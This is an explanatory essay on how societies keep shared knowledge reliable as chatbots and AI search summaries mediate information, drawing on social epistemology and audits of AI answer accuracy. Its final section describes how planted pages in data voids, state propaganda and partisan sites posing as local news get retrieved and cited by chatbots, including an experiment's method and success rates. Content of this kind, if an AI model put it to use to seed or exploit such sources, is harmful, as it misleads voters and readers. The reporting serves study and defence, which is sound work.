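# How societies keep shared knowledge reliable when AI mediates information

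## What makes shared knowledge reliable

Collective epistemics is how a society finds out, checks, passes on and corrects what it takes to be true. Laboratories, courts, newspapers, schools, encyclopedias and conversations between neighbours all play a part. Most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, which means accepting something on someone else's word rather than observing it or reasoning it out oneself. For example, most people rely on others to measure the distance to the sun and count the votes in an election.

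Since the early 2020s, language models have come between many sources and their readers. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and write the summaries that search engines show above their results. AI mediation means that a language model selects, summarises or explains a source's information for readers. An AI answer is a reply that the model writes in place of a list of links.

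In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three ways AI can cause harm: it can persuade and manipulate people, people can rely on it so heavily for thinking that their own abilities decline, and the range of ideas can shrink as people and AI systems repeatedly draw on each other's. They also think AI could improve how societies form beliefs to an unprecedented degree, though not by default.

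### The people behind one ordinary belief

Parents in the United States who believe that a childhood vaccine is safe cannot test it themselves, so they rely on checks by others. *Monitoring Vaccine Safety* (Institute for Vaccine Safety at Johns Hopkins, 2025) describes these checks. Scientists first study the vaccine in the laboratory and in animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews their results before it permits trials in people, and an ethics board approves the safeguards for the volunteers. The first phase of trials includes 20 to 100 people, and the third includes between 1,000 and 50,000 or more. An independent panel usually monitors the trials and can call for a halt. The FDA then inspects the factory and decides whether to license the vaccine. A committee of outside experts advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get the vaccine and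 when.

Even large trials miss rare harms. Suppose an illness affects 1 in 1,000 unvaccinated people, and a vaccine doubles that risk. A trial would need 50,000 subjects to detect the increase, which is more than most trials enrol. Yet if all the 4 million children born in a year got the vaccine, it would cause 4,000 extra cases. So monitoring continues after a vaccine is licensed. Doctors and the public report suspected side effects to a national register, which gives early warning but cannot establish a cause, because it doesn't record how many doses people received or how often unvaccinated people get the same illness. To establish a cause, researchers compare rates in the linked medical records of 15 health care organisations, covering about 3% of the population. Epidemiologists have shown that rotavirus vaccines can cause a rare bowel obstruction, without knowing the biological mechanism.

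The parent sees almost none of this work and instead gets a sentence from a doctor, a leaflet, a news story or an AI answer.

### Why nobody can check everything

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that everyone is in the parent's position and that accepting it is rational. Suppose an expert has evidence for a proposition and a layperson has none, but the layperson has good reason to believe that the expert has carried out the inquiry that would yield the evidence. For Hardwig, this makes the layperson's belief in the proposition rational, even if the layperson could never carry out that inquiry, judge its quality or follow the expert's reasons. Anyone who denies this has to call most beliefs in a complex society irrational and accept that people become less rational as their society's knowledge grows.

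Even a responsible person cannot avoid relying on experts altogether, because there is too much to learn. Hardwig accepts that people can read up and think independently instead of relying on some experts, perhaps on any given one, but someone who tried this with all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking other doctors about a specialist is sensible, but it still means relying on doctors.

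Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

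Hardwig also concedes much to the sceptic. The chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, because people who only cite each other establish nothing. Laypeople can mistake a fraud for an expert, and they have no good way to choose between the best experts when those experts disagree. But they can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues.

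Philosophers have long disagreed about how much to trust a stranger's word at the outset. According to Goldman's *Social Epistemology* (2009), David Hume held that trust in testimony must rest on one's own observation of how reliable people are, while Thomas Reid thought sincere testimony credible from the start. Reid's view is hard to apply to a language model, since some philosophers deny that it has beliefs or means anything by its words. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set that question aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They start from Hardwig's argument and look for what could justify trust in an AI system, beginning with demonstrable competence. This approach is closer to Hume's, and it makes the system's track record very important.

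### Goldman's test

Hardwig explains why people must depend on others but gives little help in deciding which arrangements deserve that dependence. Goldman proposes judging a social practice by whether it leads people to true beliefs. On any question, he ranks a true belief above suspended judgement, and suspended judgement above a false belief. He also counts 90% confidence in a truth as better than 70%. *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) ("veritistic" means centred on truth) lists editors, publishers, referees and communication technologies. The test covers all of these, and therefore chatbots too.

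Goldman's main example is the forensic laboratory. In most places one laboratory serves each court system, and its staff know that prosecutors hope for a match between the crime scene and the defendant. The economist Roger Koppl argued that this monopoly leads to false matches and ran a gaming experiment that mimicked the situation. The systematic error rate fell by two-thirds when three laboratories reported instead of one. A game differs from a real laboratory, but the example shows that the test is meant to identify which set of rules produces fewer mistakes, rather than to judge individual analysts.

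True belief for everyone is sometimes the wrong aim. People have a right to keep their medical records private, and a reporter who protects a source keeps the public ignorant of one fact so that it can learn a more important one. Goldman loosened the test to allow for such cases. The test is also hard to apply in practice, because whoever uses it must already know the truth. Researchers can ask a chatbot questions with known answers, but the answers to questions about tomorrow's news are not yet known. So it also helps to look at the features of a system that tend to produce true beliefs and expose false ones.

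### Five conditions

Five such features follow fairly directly from these arguments and from research on how societies cope with crises: sources are partly independent of one another, people can trace and check claims, errors get corrected, people are rewarded for finding things out, and people know which facts others also accept.

Independence matters because separate sources seldom make the same mistake. The mathematician Condorcet expressed this advantage in a formula in the eighteenth century. The Institute for Vaccine Safety notes that one study is usually not enough to establish that a vaccine causes an illness, and that the case is much stronger when different investigators find the same thing in different populations, sometimes by different methods. Scientists can only be partly independent, since they share textbooks, instruments and funders, but some of the separation has to be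 real. Goldman points out that three forensic laboratories might need to be kept from seeing each other's reports, or they could collude.

Wikipedia is the most familiar example of tracing. Its rules ask editors to cite a published source for any claim readers are likely to challenge, and it keeps past versions of articles so anyone can see who changed what. A doubtful reader can start checking from a footnote, though footnotes still rely on trust (Hardwig calls most of them appeals to authority). Sometimes it takes a professional to check a claim. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children, reporting that the parents of eight of them said autism had followed the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. As *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* recounts, the journalist Brian Deer revealed in 2004 that the paper had concealed how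 selectively Wakefield chose the children, and that Wakefield had taken money from a lawyer who was suing pharmaceutical companies over the vaccine.

The same case shows how slow correction can be. Other researchers had published contrary findings within a year, and ten of the paper's thirteen authors withdrew the claim about autism in 2004, but *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010. A retraction also has to reach the people who rely on the work. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* (Suelzer, Deal and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,153 works that cite the paper. Most cited it critically, but many of the works published after 2010 did not mention the retraction.

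Money, reputation and legal risk all affect whether people investigate. Somebody has to pay for work like Deer's, and the law can make it more expensive. British libel law requires a newspaper to prove that what it printed is true. *The Wall Street Journal* once reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring the bank accounts of prominent businesses, but it could not prove this in open court because the surveillance was secret. In 2006 Britain's highest court accepted the paper's argument that the article was in the public interest. Goldman thinks the ruling will probably give the public more true beliefs, because fear of lawsuits had kept accurate stories out of print.

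The last condition is easier to overlook. A fact is more useful when everybody knows that the others know it too. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes how false rumours about the British lender Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp in 2019 and prompted withdrawals, although the bank was solvent. A depositor who knew the rumour was false still had some reason to withdraw money, because a sound bank can fail if enough frightened customers do so. An evening news bulletin that most of the country watches helps counter this kind of panic because viewers learn both the fact and that their neighbours have heard it.

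### Epistemic security and the record before AI

Pressure on a society tests all five conditions at once. Researchers use the term "epistemic security" for a society's capacity to produce, share and act on reliable information, even under stress or attack. The definition has shifted slightly. The Alan Turing Institute's 2020 report *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* emphasized averting threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess information. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) emphasizes the collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information in the first place. The newer report grew out of workshops in September 2025 at which 30 experts worked through four hypothetical crises, including a bank panic and a chemical attack. Such exercises can identify plausible weak points, but not how likely each one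 is to fail. Some weak points are already documented. Before the 2024 riots that followed an attack in Southport, England, official information came late, and invented stories about the attacker's identity filled the gap.

Many of these failures have nothing to do with language models. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* reports that MMR vaccination in a UK cohort fell from 93% in 1993–1998 to 87% in 1999–2004, after Wakefield's paper. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* notes that measles outbreaks followed. It also cites a Danish study of 657,461 children that found no connection between the vaccine and autism, but the study was published in 2019, two decades after the scare began.

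The chain behind the parent's belief is under more strain now than it was then. In December 2025, the World Health Organization published an analysis in which its expert panel again found no causal link between vaccines and autism, based on 31 studies from several countries (CIDRAP, *WHO expert panel reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*). *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the US CDC's website still described as not evidence-based the claim that vaccines do not cause autism. In August, President Trump ordered the government to recommend fewer childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for a rise in autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) found that the health secretary's research project had produced no evidence for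 that claim after more than a year.

A parent who consults both official bodies therefore gets contradictory answers. Nearly all the evidence supports one side, although the disagreement resembles Hardwig's case of divided experts. A reader can find out how one-sided the evidence is only by looking past the official statements and reading the studies. An AI answer that sent more people to those studies would improve on what many of them have now. AI mediation should be compared with the newspapers, agencies, search results and rumours that people actually relied on, a record that includes the twelve years it took to retract one bad paper.

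### How a language model answers, and how many people ask

A language model can answer questions using information from its training. During training, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model becomes good at predicting the next piece of text. The parameters come to store a vast amount of information about the world. When the model answers from this information alone, it generates the reply piece by piece without consulting any documents, and it ordinarily has no record of which texts a given statement is based on. Without outside sources, it also lacks information about events after its training data ends.

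An AI system can also answer from retrieved pages by running a search and copying text from some of the results into the model's input. The model then writes a reply based on that text, usually with links. A reply is grounded if the linked sources fully support it, and the reader can then trace its claims to those sources. The reader still depends on which pages the search returned and which passages the model used, and the model may mix in material from training. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, a model working from training alone would reflect decades of text, but with retrieval the reply could depend on whether the search found the WHO's page or the CDC's.

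The best international figures on how many people get news from chatbots come from the *Digital News Report 2026*, an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Use is highest among the young (17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely. Of those users, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is, a check few readers had time for before.

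Trust is more divided. Of the public, 20% trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* describes the 37% figure as the lowest since the institute began measuring in 2015. Among people who use the chatbots, 44% trust them, compared with 17% of those who do not. Using chatbots may have increased people's trust, or people who were already inclined to trust chatbots may have been more likely to start using them. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations. These figures also do not measure whether the answers are true, which is the criterion in Goldman's test.

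The 10% figure also leaves out a large part of AI mediation, because the survey question covered only standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. By March 2026, Google had introduced AI summaries in every market surveyed except France. Google doesn't show them for some searches, especially those about breaking news, but it does for background questions about the same events, so many people who have never opened a chatbot have read news summaries written by a language model.

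## How accurate AI answers are, and whether readers can check them

An AI search system usually rewrites a question as search queries, retrieves pages, chooses passages from them, then writes a reply and attaches links. Companies publish few details of how their systems do this, but auditors have collected enough mistakes to show what can go wrong.

### From question to answer

The rewritten queries have to include details the user left unsaid, such as the date. In June 2025, Portugal's public broadcaster asked Microsoft's chatbot Copilot who had won the legislative elections. Copilot gave the results from 2024, although the country had voted again in May. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters whose members tested four chatbots. The mistake could have come from a query without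 a year or from a failure at a later step, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Retrieval can only return pages that the search engine has stored and is allowed to use. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI systems from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test, so ordinary users may get answers from fewer news sources than the testers did. Other facts are hard to find on any page of text. For example, a system needs a map or a lookup tool to work out which congressional district a street address belongs to. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The chatbots failed to find the district 48% of the time and were wrong in 22% of the cases where they named one, so they gave the right district about 41% of the time.

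A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the system passes it only some of what it retrieves, and the selection can be bad. Copilot's statement that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford came from a 2006 BBC article. Google's Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as fact when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Sources can also conflict. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes an answer that gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed.

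A model can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. Google's system found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but it answered that there was no record of his induction. In May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply, perhaps because it mixed in old information from training. Models also often guess when they lack the information to answer.

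Some systems have the model insert links as it writes, while others match pages to the finished sentences. Neither method guarantees that the linked page supports the sentence. When ChatGPT also named Francis as pope, it linked to an unrelated Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT Search launched, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it to identify the sources of 200 quotations, and it was wrong 146 times.

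### Google's answers became more accurate and harder to check

At the request of *The New York Times*, the start-up Oumi audited AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI had compiled to test language models. Its software entered each question into Google and saved the AI answer and the passages it linked to. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the answer was correct, and one of its own models to judge whether the linked passages supported each claim. It ran the audit in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

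The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. That means about 54% of all answers with Gemini 2 were both correct and fully supported by the links (0.85 × 0.63), compared with about 40% with Gemini 3 (0.91 × 0.44).

| Of every 100 answers | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
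|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links support every claim | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, but the links do not support every claim | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

So users got six more correct answers per hundred, but 14 fewer that were correct and that they could fully confirm from the links.

This second number depends on a stricter test. An answer counted as correct if it got the fact in the question right, but it counted as grounded only if every claim in it was supported, including details nobody had asked for. Longer answers therefore fail more often. If each claim has a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, an answer with five claims passes 59% of the time and one with ten passes 35%. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers than Gemini 2, some of the decline would come from length alone. Oumi also counted individual claims and found that the linked passages supported 67% of those in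 Gemini 3's answers, though the rest were not necessarily false.

Oumi checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a reader who read the whole page might find support that the audit missed. Nobody outside Google knows exactly what text Gemini received, so Oumi had to assume it was the passages, page titles and web addresses. Oumi also sells tools for building models like the one that did the checking. A person verified a small sample of the model's judgements. On 25 accurate answers, the model produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives, which is reassuring but limited evidence of how well it judged thousands of answers.

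Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". Google objects that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which makes them harder than average, and intended them for models without internet access. Google prefers a version with about a quarter of the questions, whose answers its own researchers have checked. Oumi replied that each Gemini model's scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

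Google is right that 91% is a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday searches. The objection matters less for the change between the two rounds, since Oumi used the same questions both times and compared the models on those for which it could get usable answers from both. It matters a great deal for estimates of how many wrong answers Google gives, because they apply the error rate on difficult quiz questions to everyday searches, such as those for opening hours and football scores. *The New York Times* estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, according to the extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) estimates 616 million a day, assuming that half of all searches produce an AI answer.

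### Answers about the news

The EBU study used questions that people had really asked. Working with the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions included "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated about 3,000 answers, including some to extra questions on local topics, and the main results cover 2,709.

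The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three chatbots. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, at 18% to 22% of answers.

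How often answers had significant problems depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots did particularly badly on fast-moving stories. All of them had trouble with the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, apparently because they combined articles from different days. Some of the other mistakes were small but legally important. For example, Gemini wrote that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law covered selling and supplying them.

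There are reasons to read the 45% cautiously. The journalists work for organisations that compete with chatbots for audiences, and the report calls for regulators to act. Each prompt also asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This let the broadcasters see how chatbots used their reporting, but most people don't write prompts like that, and the instruction may have led to more false attributions to the broadcasters. However, the study did not use trick questions, and staff rechecked every significant problem the journalists had flagged.

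The bigger limitation is that the answers are now about 18 months old. The broadcasters collected them between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-4o and Gemini used Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT before the report came out that October. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an article about the EBU's campaign for rules on AI-generated news, still quoted the figures in July 2026.

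The results were already improving at the time. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and in the BBC's own set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The comparison is rough because the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237, and the second probably had fewer breaking stories. Today's chatbots would very likely have significant problems in fewer than 45% of their answers. But Oumi's results suggest that sourcing may not have improved as much as accuracy.

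### Answers about voting

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted a burst of newer audits. The most detailed audit on voting rules comes from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that commissioned the consulting firm Dewey Square Group to test seven AI products. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), written by IFPG's founder, describes the interim results. The researchers asked questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

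In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. They did not observe anyone being misled. Across all kinds of questions, including ones about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

Error rates differed widely between products. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, Copilot to about one in four and ChatGPT to about one in ten. If all seven products contributed equally to the sample, the other four would average about 7%. The products also responded to 32% of the voting questions in Spanish with a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

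The radio network NPR asked the companies to comment, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its API, a connection for software developers, where some of its safeguards may have been switched off. IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot handles election questions. OpenAI objected to an experiment that deliberately sought a particular response. This objection applies more to NPR's own test, which pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to questions about registration deadlines.

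Anthropic's objection would matter if the API and the website gave different answers, because the one-in-three figure would then not describe what voters saw. IFPG's comparison is evidence against such a difference, though it was an internal check.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports more favourable results from a Princeton University audit led by Kevin Greene, which tested chatbots and Google's AI answers on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. Answers were mostly accurate, about 92% to 95% of the time, although some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and Spanish speakers also fared worse in the other audit. Bode and Groome also cite a survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election.

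Other researchers have found that accuracy has improved over time. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 the nonprofit States United found verifiable factual errors in 6.9% of Google's AI answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers to voters' questions. States United's *AI and Elections*, published before the midterms, found that accuracy had since improved but the answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. The nonprofit was also concerned that the answers often relied on crowdsourced websites and failed to direct voters to official sources.

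### Why the rates differ so much

Audits have found failure rates for AI answers ranging from about 5% to 90%. The highest figure comes from the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

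| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, in Bode and Groome | How to vote | An inaccurate answer | About 5–8% |
| Oumi, second round | Hard factual questions | A wrong answer to the question | 9% |
| IFPG, in Gardner | How to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| EBU | The news | Any significant problem, including sourcing and context | 45% |
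| Forum AI, in Bloomberg | Elections | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

Much of the spread comes from the different definitions in the third column. If the EBU had counted only accuracy problems, its 45% would be 20%. If Oumi had counted every answer that was wrong or not fully grounded, its 9% would be about 60%. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers "incomplete or outdated". That is a broader definition than IFPG's, because an answer can be incomplete without containing a mistake.

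The audits also tested different products at different times and used different judges. A journalist who has covered a story for months will notice a missing caveat that GPT-5 isn't checking for when it compares an answer with a single known fact. IFPG and Princeton both tested voting rules, but their results can't show whether chatbots in general are right 86% or 95% of the time, because each average depends on the products and states included. Comparisons are safest within one audit, such as Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, Spanish with English, or answers about a trade war with answers about the World Cup.

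### What people would otherwise have believed

An error rate also means little without a comparison. The Decoder points out that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results. Websites contain mistakes too, and people click on the wrong page, misread the right one or give up. The EBU accepts that all news organisations sometimes make the kinds of errors it found in chatbots, but says the organisations have procedures for correcting them.

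Suppose 100 people look something up using links alone, and 80 find the right answer, 5 get a wrong one and 15 give up. Suppose also that with AI answers, 91 get the right answer and 9 get a wrong one. The AI answers have then produced 11 more true beliefs and 4 more false ones. By Goldman's ranking, in which a false belief is worse than no belief, this is a gain for some people and a loss for others. The tradeoff looks good for a quiz question but might not for a voter registration deadline, because someone who gave up on searching could still phone the election office, while someone with the wrong date has no reason to.

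The Oumi, EBU and IFPG audits examined the AI answers themselves, so they can identify bad products and track improvements, but they cannot show whether AI answers leave the public better or worse informed. A proper test of that would assign people at random to AI answers, ordinary search or a news site, then measure what they believed and how confident they were.

### Whether readers check

Links help only if readers follow them. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Skipping the links may be a sensible way to save time when most answers are right, but a correct answer without support looks just like a wrong one. The BBC found in 2025 that just over a third of UK adults completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries.

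Opening a linked source does not always reveal an error, because the source may be wrong too. Anyone who opened the Hall of Fame page would have seen Yo-Yo Ma's name and known that Google's answer was wrong. But a reader checking the answer about the Bob Marley Museum could have opened a page that gave the same wrong year.

Everyone who opens a newspaper article or a Wikipedia page sees the same text, so if a few careful readers spot a mistake, an editor can correct it for everyone else. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question seconds apart. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But some gave outdated facts as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as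 if they applied everywhere, and in a handful of cases a chatbot answered the same question inconsistently. A reader who spots a mistake can report it to the company, but there is no shared page to correct, and the next person to ask may get the same mistake, a different one or the right answer.

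## How planted and partisan sources enter AI answers

Most of the mistakes in those audits look like accidents. But people who want an AI answer to favour their side can influence it without access to the model, because the model depends on text that anyone can publish. They can put up pages for a chatbot to find when it searches the web, or spread text so widely that some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Planted pages can affect answers within weeks, though a company can stop this by blocking the site. Influencing a model through its training data takes longer, and a company cannot simply delete what the model has learned.

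### Data voids

A data void is a question or search term that few reliable pages cover. Researchers first described the problem in ordinary search engines. After the mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and anyone who searched for the town's name could find those claims.

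On a well-covered subject, a planted page competes with many others for the limited text that a model can take in. In a data void, where little has been published, it may be the only relevant page. Search results at least look odd then, because the reader sees unfamiliar blogs and forums and no known outlet. A chatbot turns the same pages into a fluent paragraph, which can hide how unfamiliar the sources are.

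Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how often a single planted page makes it into AI answers. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 156 of the 504 answers (31%), nearly always as a cited source. Of the answers that cited a planted page or used its content, 73% gave no warning about the page.

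The choice of website mattered most. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, and pages on new sites that Google had indexed appeared in 29%. Pages on new sites that the researchers left for search engines to discover never appeared. Claims tied to breaking news appeared most often and conspiracy theories least often, perhaps because loaded questions make models more cautious. Wording the question sceptically had no clear effect on whether the page appeared, but warnings came with 41% of the affected answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% of those to neutral ones.

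The 31% applies only to questions that already contain the planted claim or term, so someone must first introduce readers to it, for instance on a parents' forum. An AI answer can also cite a page without endorsing it. On the other hand, a real campaign could publish dozens of pages that seem to confirm one another.

### Chatbots and state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of falsehoods that had already attracted attention. NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.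 In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). Three of the engines also showed AI summaries above their results, 62 in total. Most of the summaries corrected the falsehood, but they failed at a higher rate than the ordinary links, so at least 10 of the 62 failed. Most of Google's summaries were right, most of Bing's were wrong, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

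These scores count only complete failures. The chatbots clearly debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, which leaves nearly a fifth of their answers muddled. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The caveat that no official source confirmed the story didn't appear until the sixth paragraph of the answer.

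NPR was lenient with the search engines too. A results page passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. One of the four engines was Russia's Yandex. If Yandex accounted for many of the 18 failures, the chatbots' lead over Google and Bing would be smaller than it appears from the totals. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still offered useful context and links.

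The chatbots also had an advantage because NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact-check of every narrative. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that newspapers also cover, so their articles may not explain the whole difference. But a published correction gives a chatbot something to retrieve, and later models may learn it in training. A chatbot can also find corrections that most readers would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish.

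Fresh claims are harder for chatbots to handle. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its regular audits test claims in the month they are spreading and include prompts that imitate people trying to misuse the chatbot. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) put the average failure rate at 35%, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots have changed since then, so the gap between 35% and NPR's 7% reflects newer models as well as easier questions.

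### Partisan sites that look like local news

A slanted page may contain no false statements. If a page accurately lists one candidate's policies and leaves out the opponent's, fact-checkers have no false claim to debunk, so a model's ability to recognise debunked claims doesn't help. To detect the slant, the model would have to identify who runs the site and what is missing from it.

Shortly before the 2026 midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the site had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of 37 similar sites, most of which promote Democrats, and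 NPR could not find out who runs them. Ten of the sites covered competitive House races, and ChatGPT cited them in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected (Bot Mutiny, *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds*, 2026). A question about one House candidate's plans is close to a data void, because few other outlets cover those plans in detail.

NewsGuard had found a similar pattern a month earlier. Its analysts picked 12 partisan sites that pose as local news, six on each side, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from the analysts' article in *Politico*. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and in 7.7% the text of the answer cited nothing else. Only one answer described the source as partisan.

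ChatGPT cited the sites most often (70.8%) and xAI's Grok least often (29.2%), but each chatbot answered only 24 questions, so a single answer moves its rate by about four percentage points. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning sites published far more, which may explain the difference. NewsGuard chose topics it knew the sites had covered, so the overall rate of 48.2% does not apply to election questions in general. The analysts counted citations and did not measure whether the answers contained errors or changed votes.

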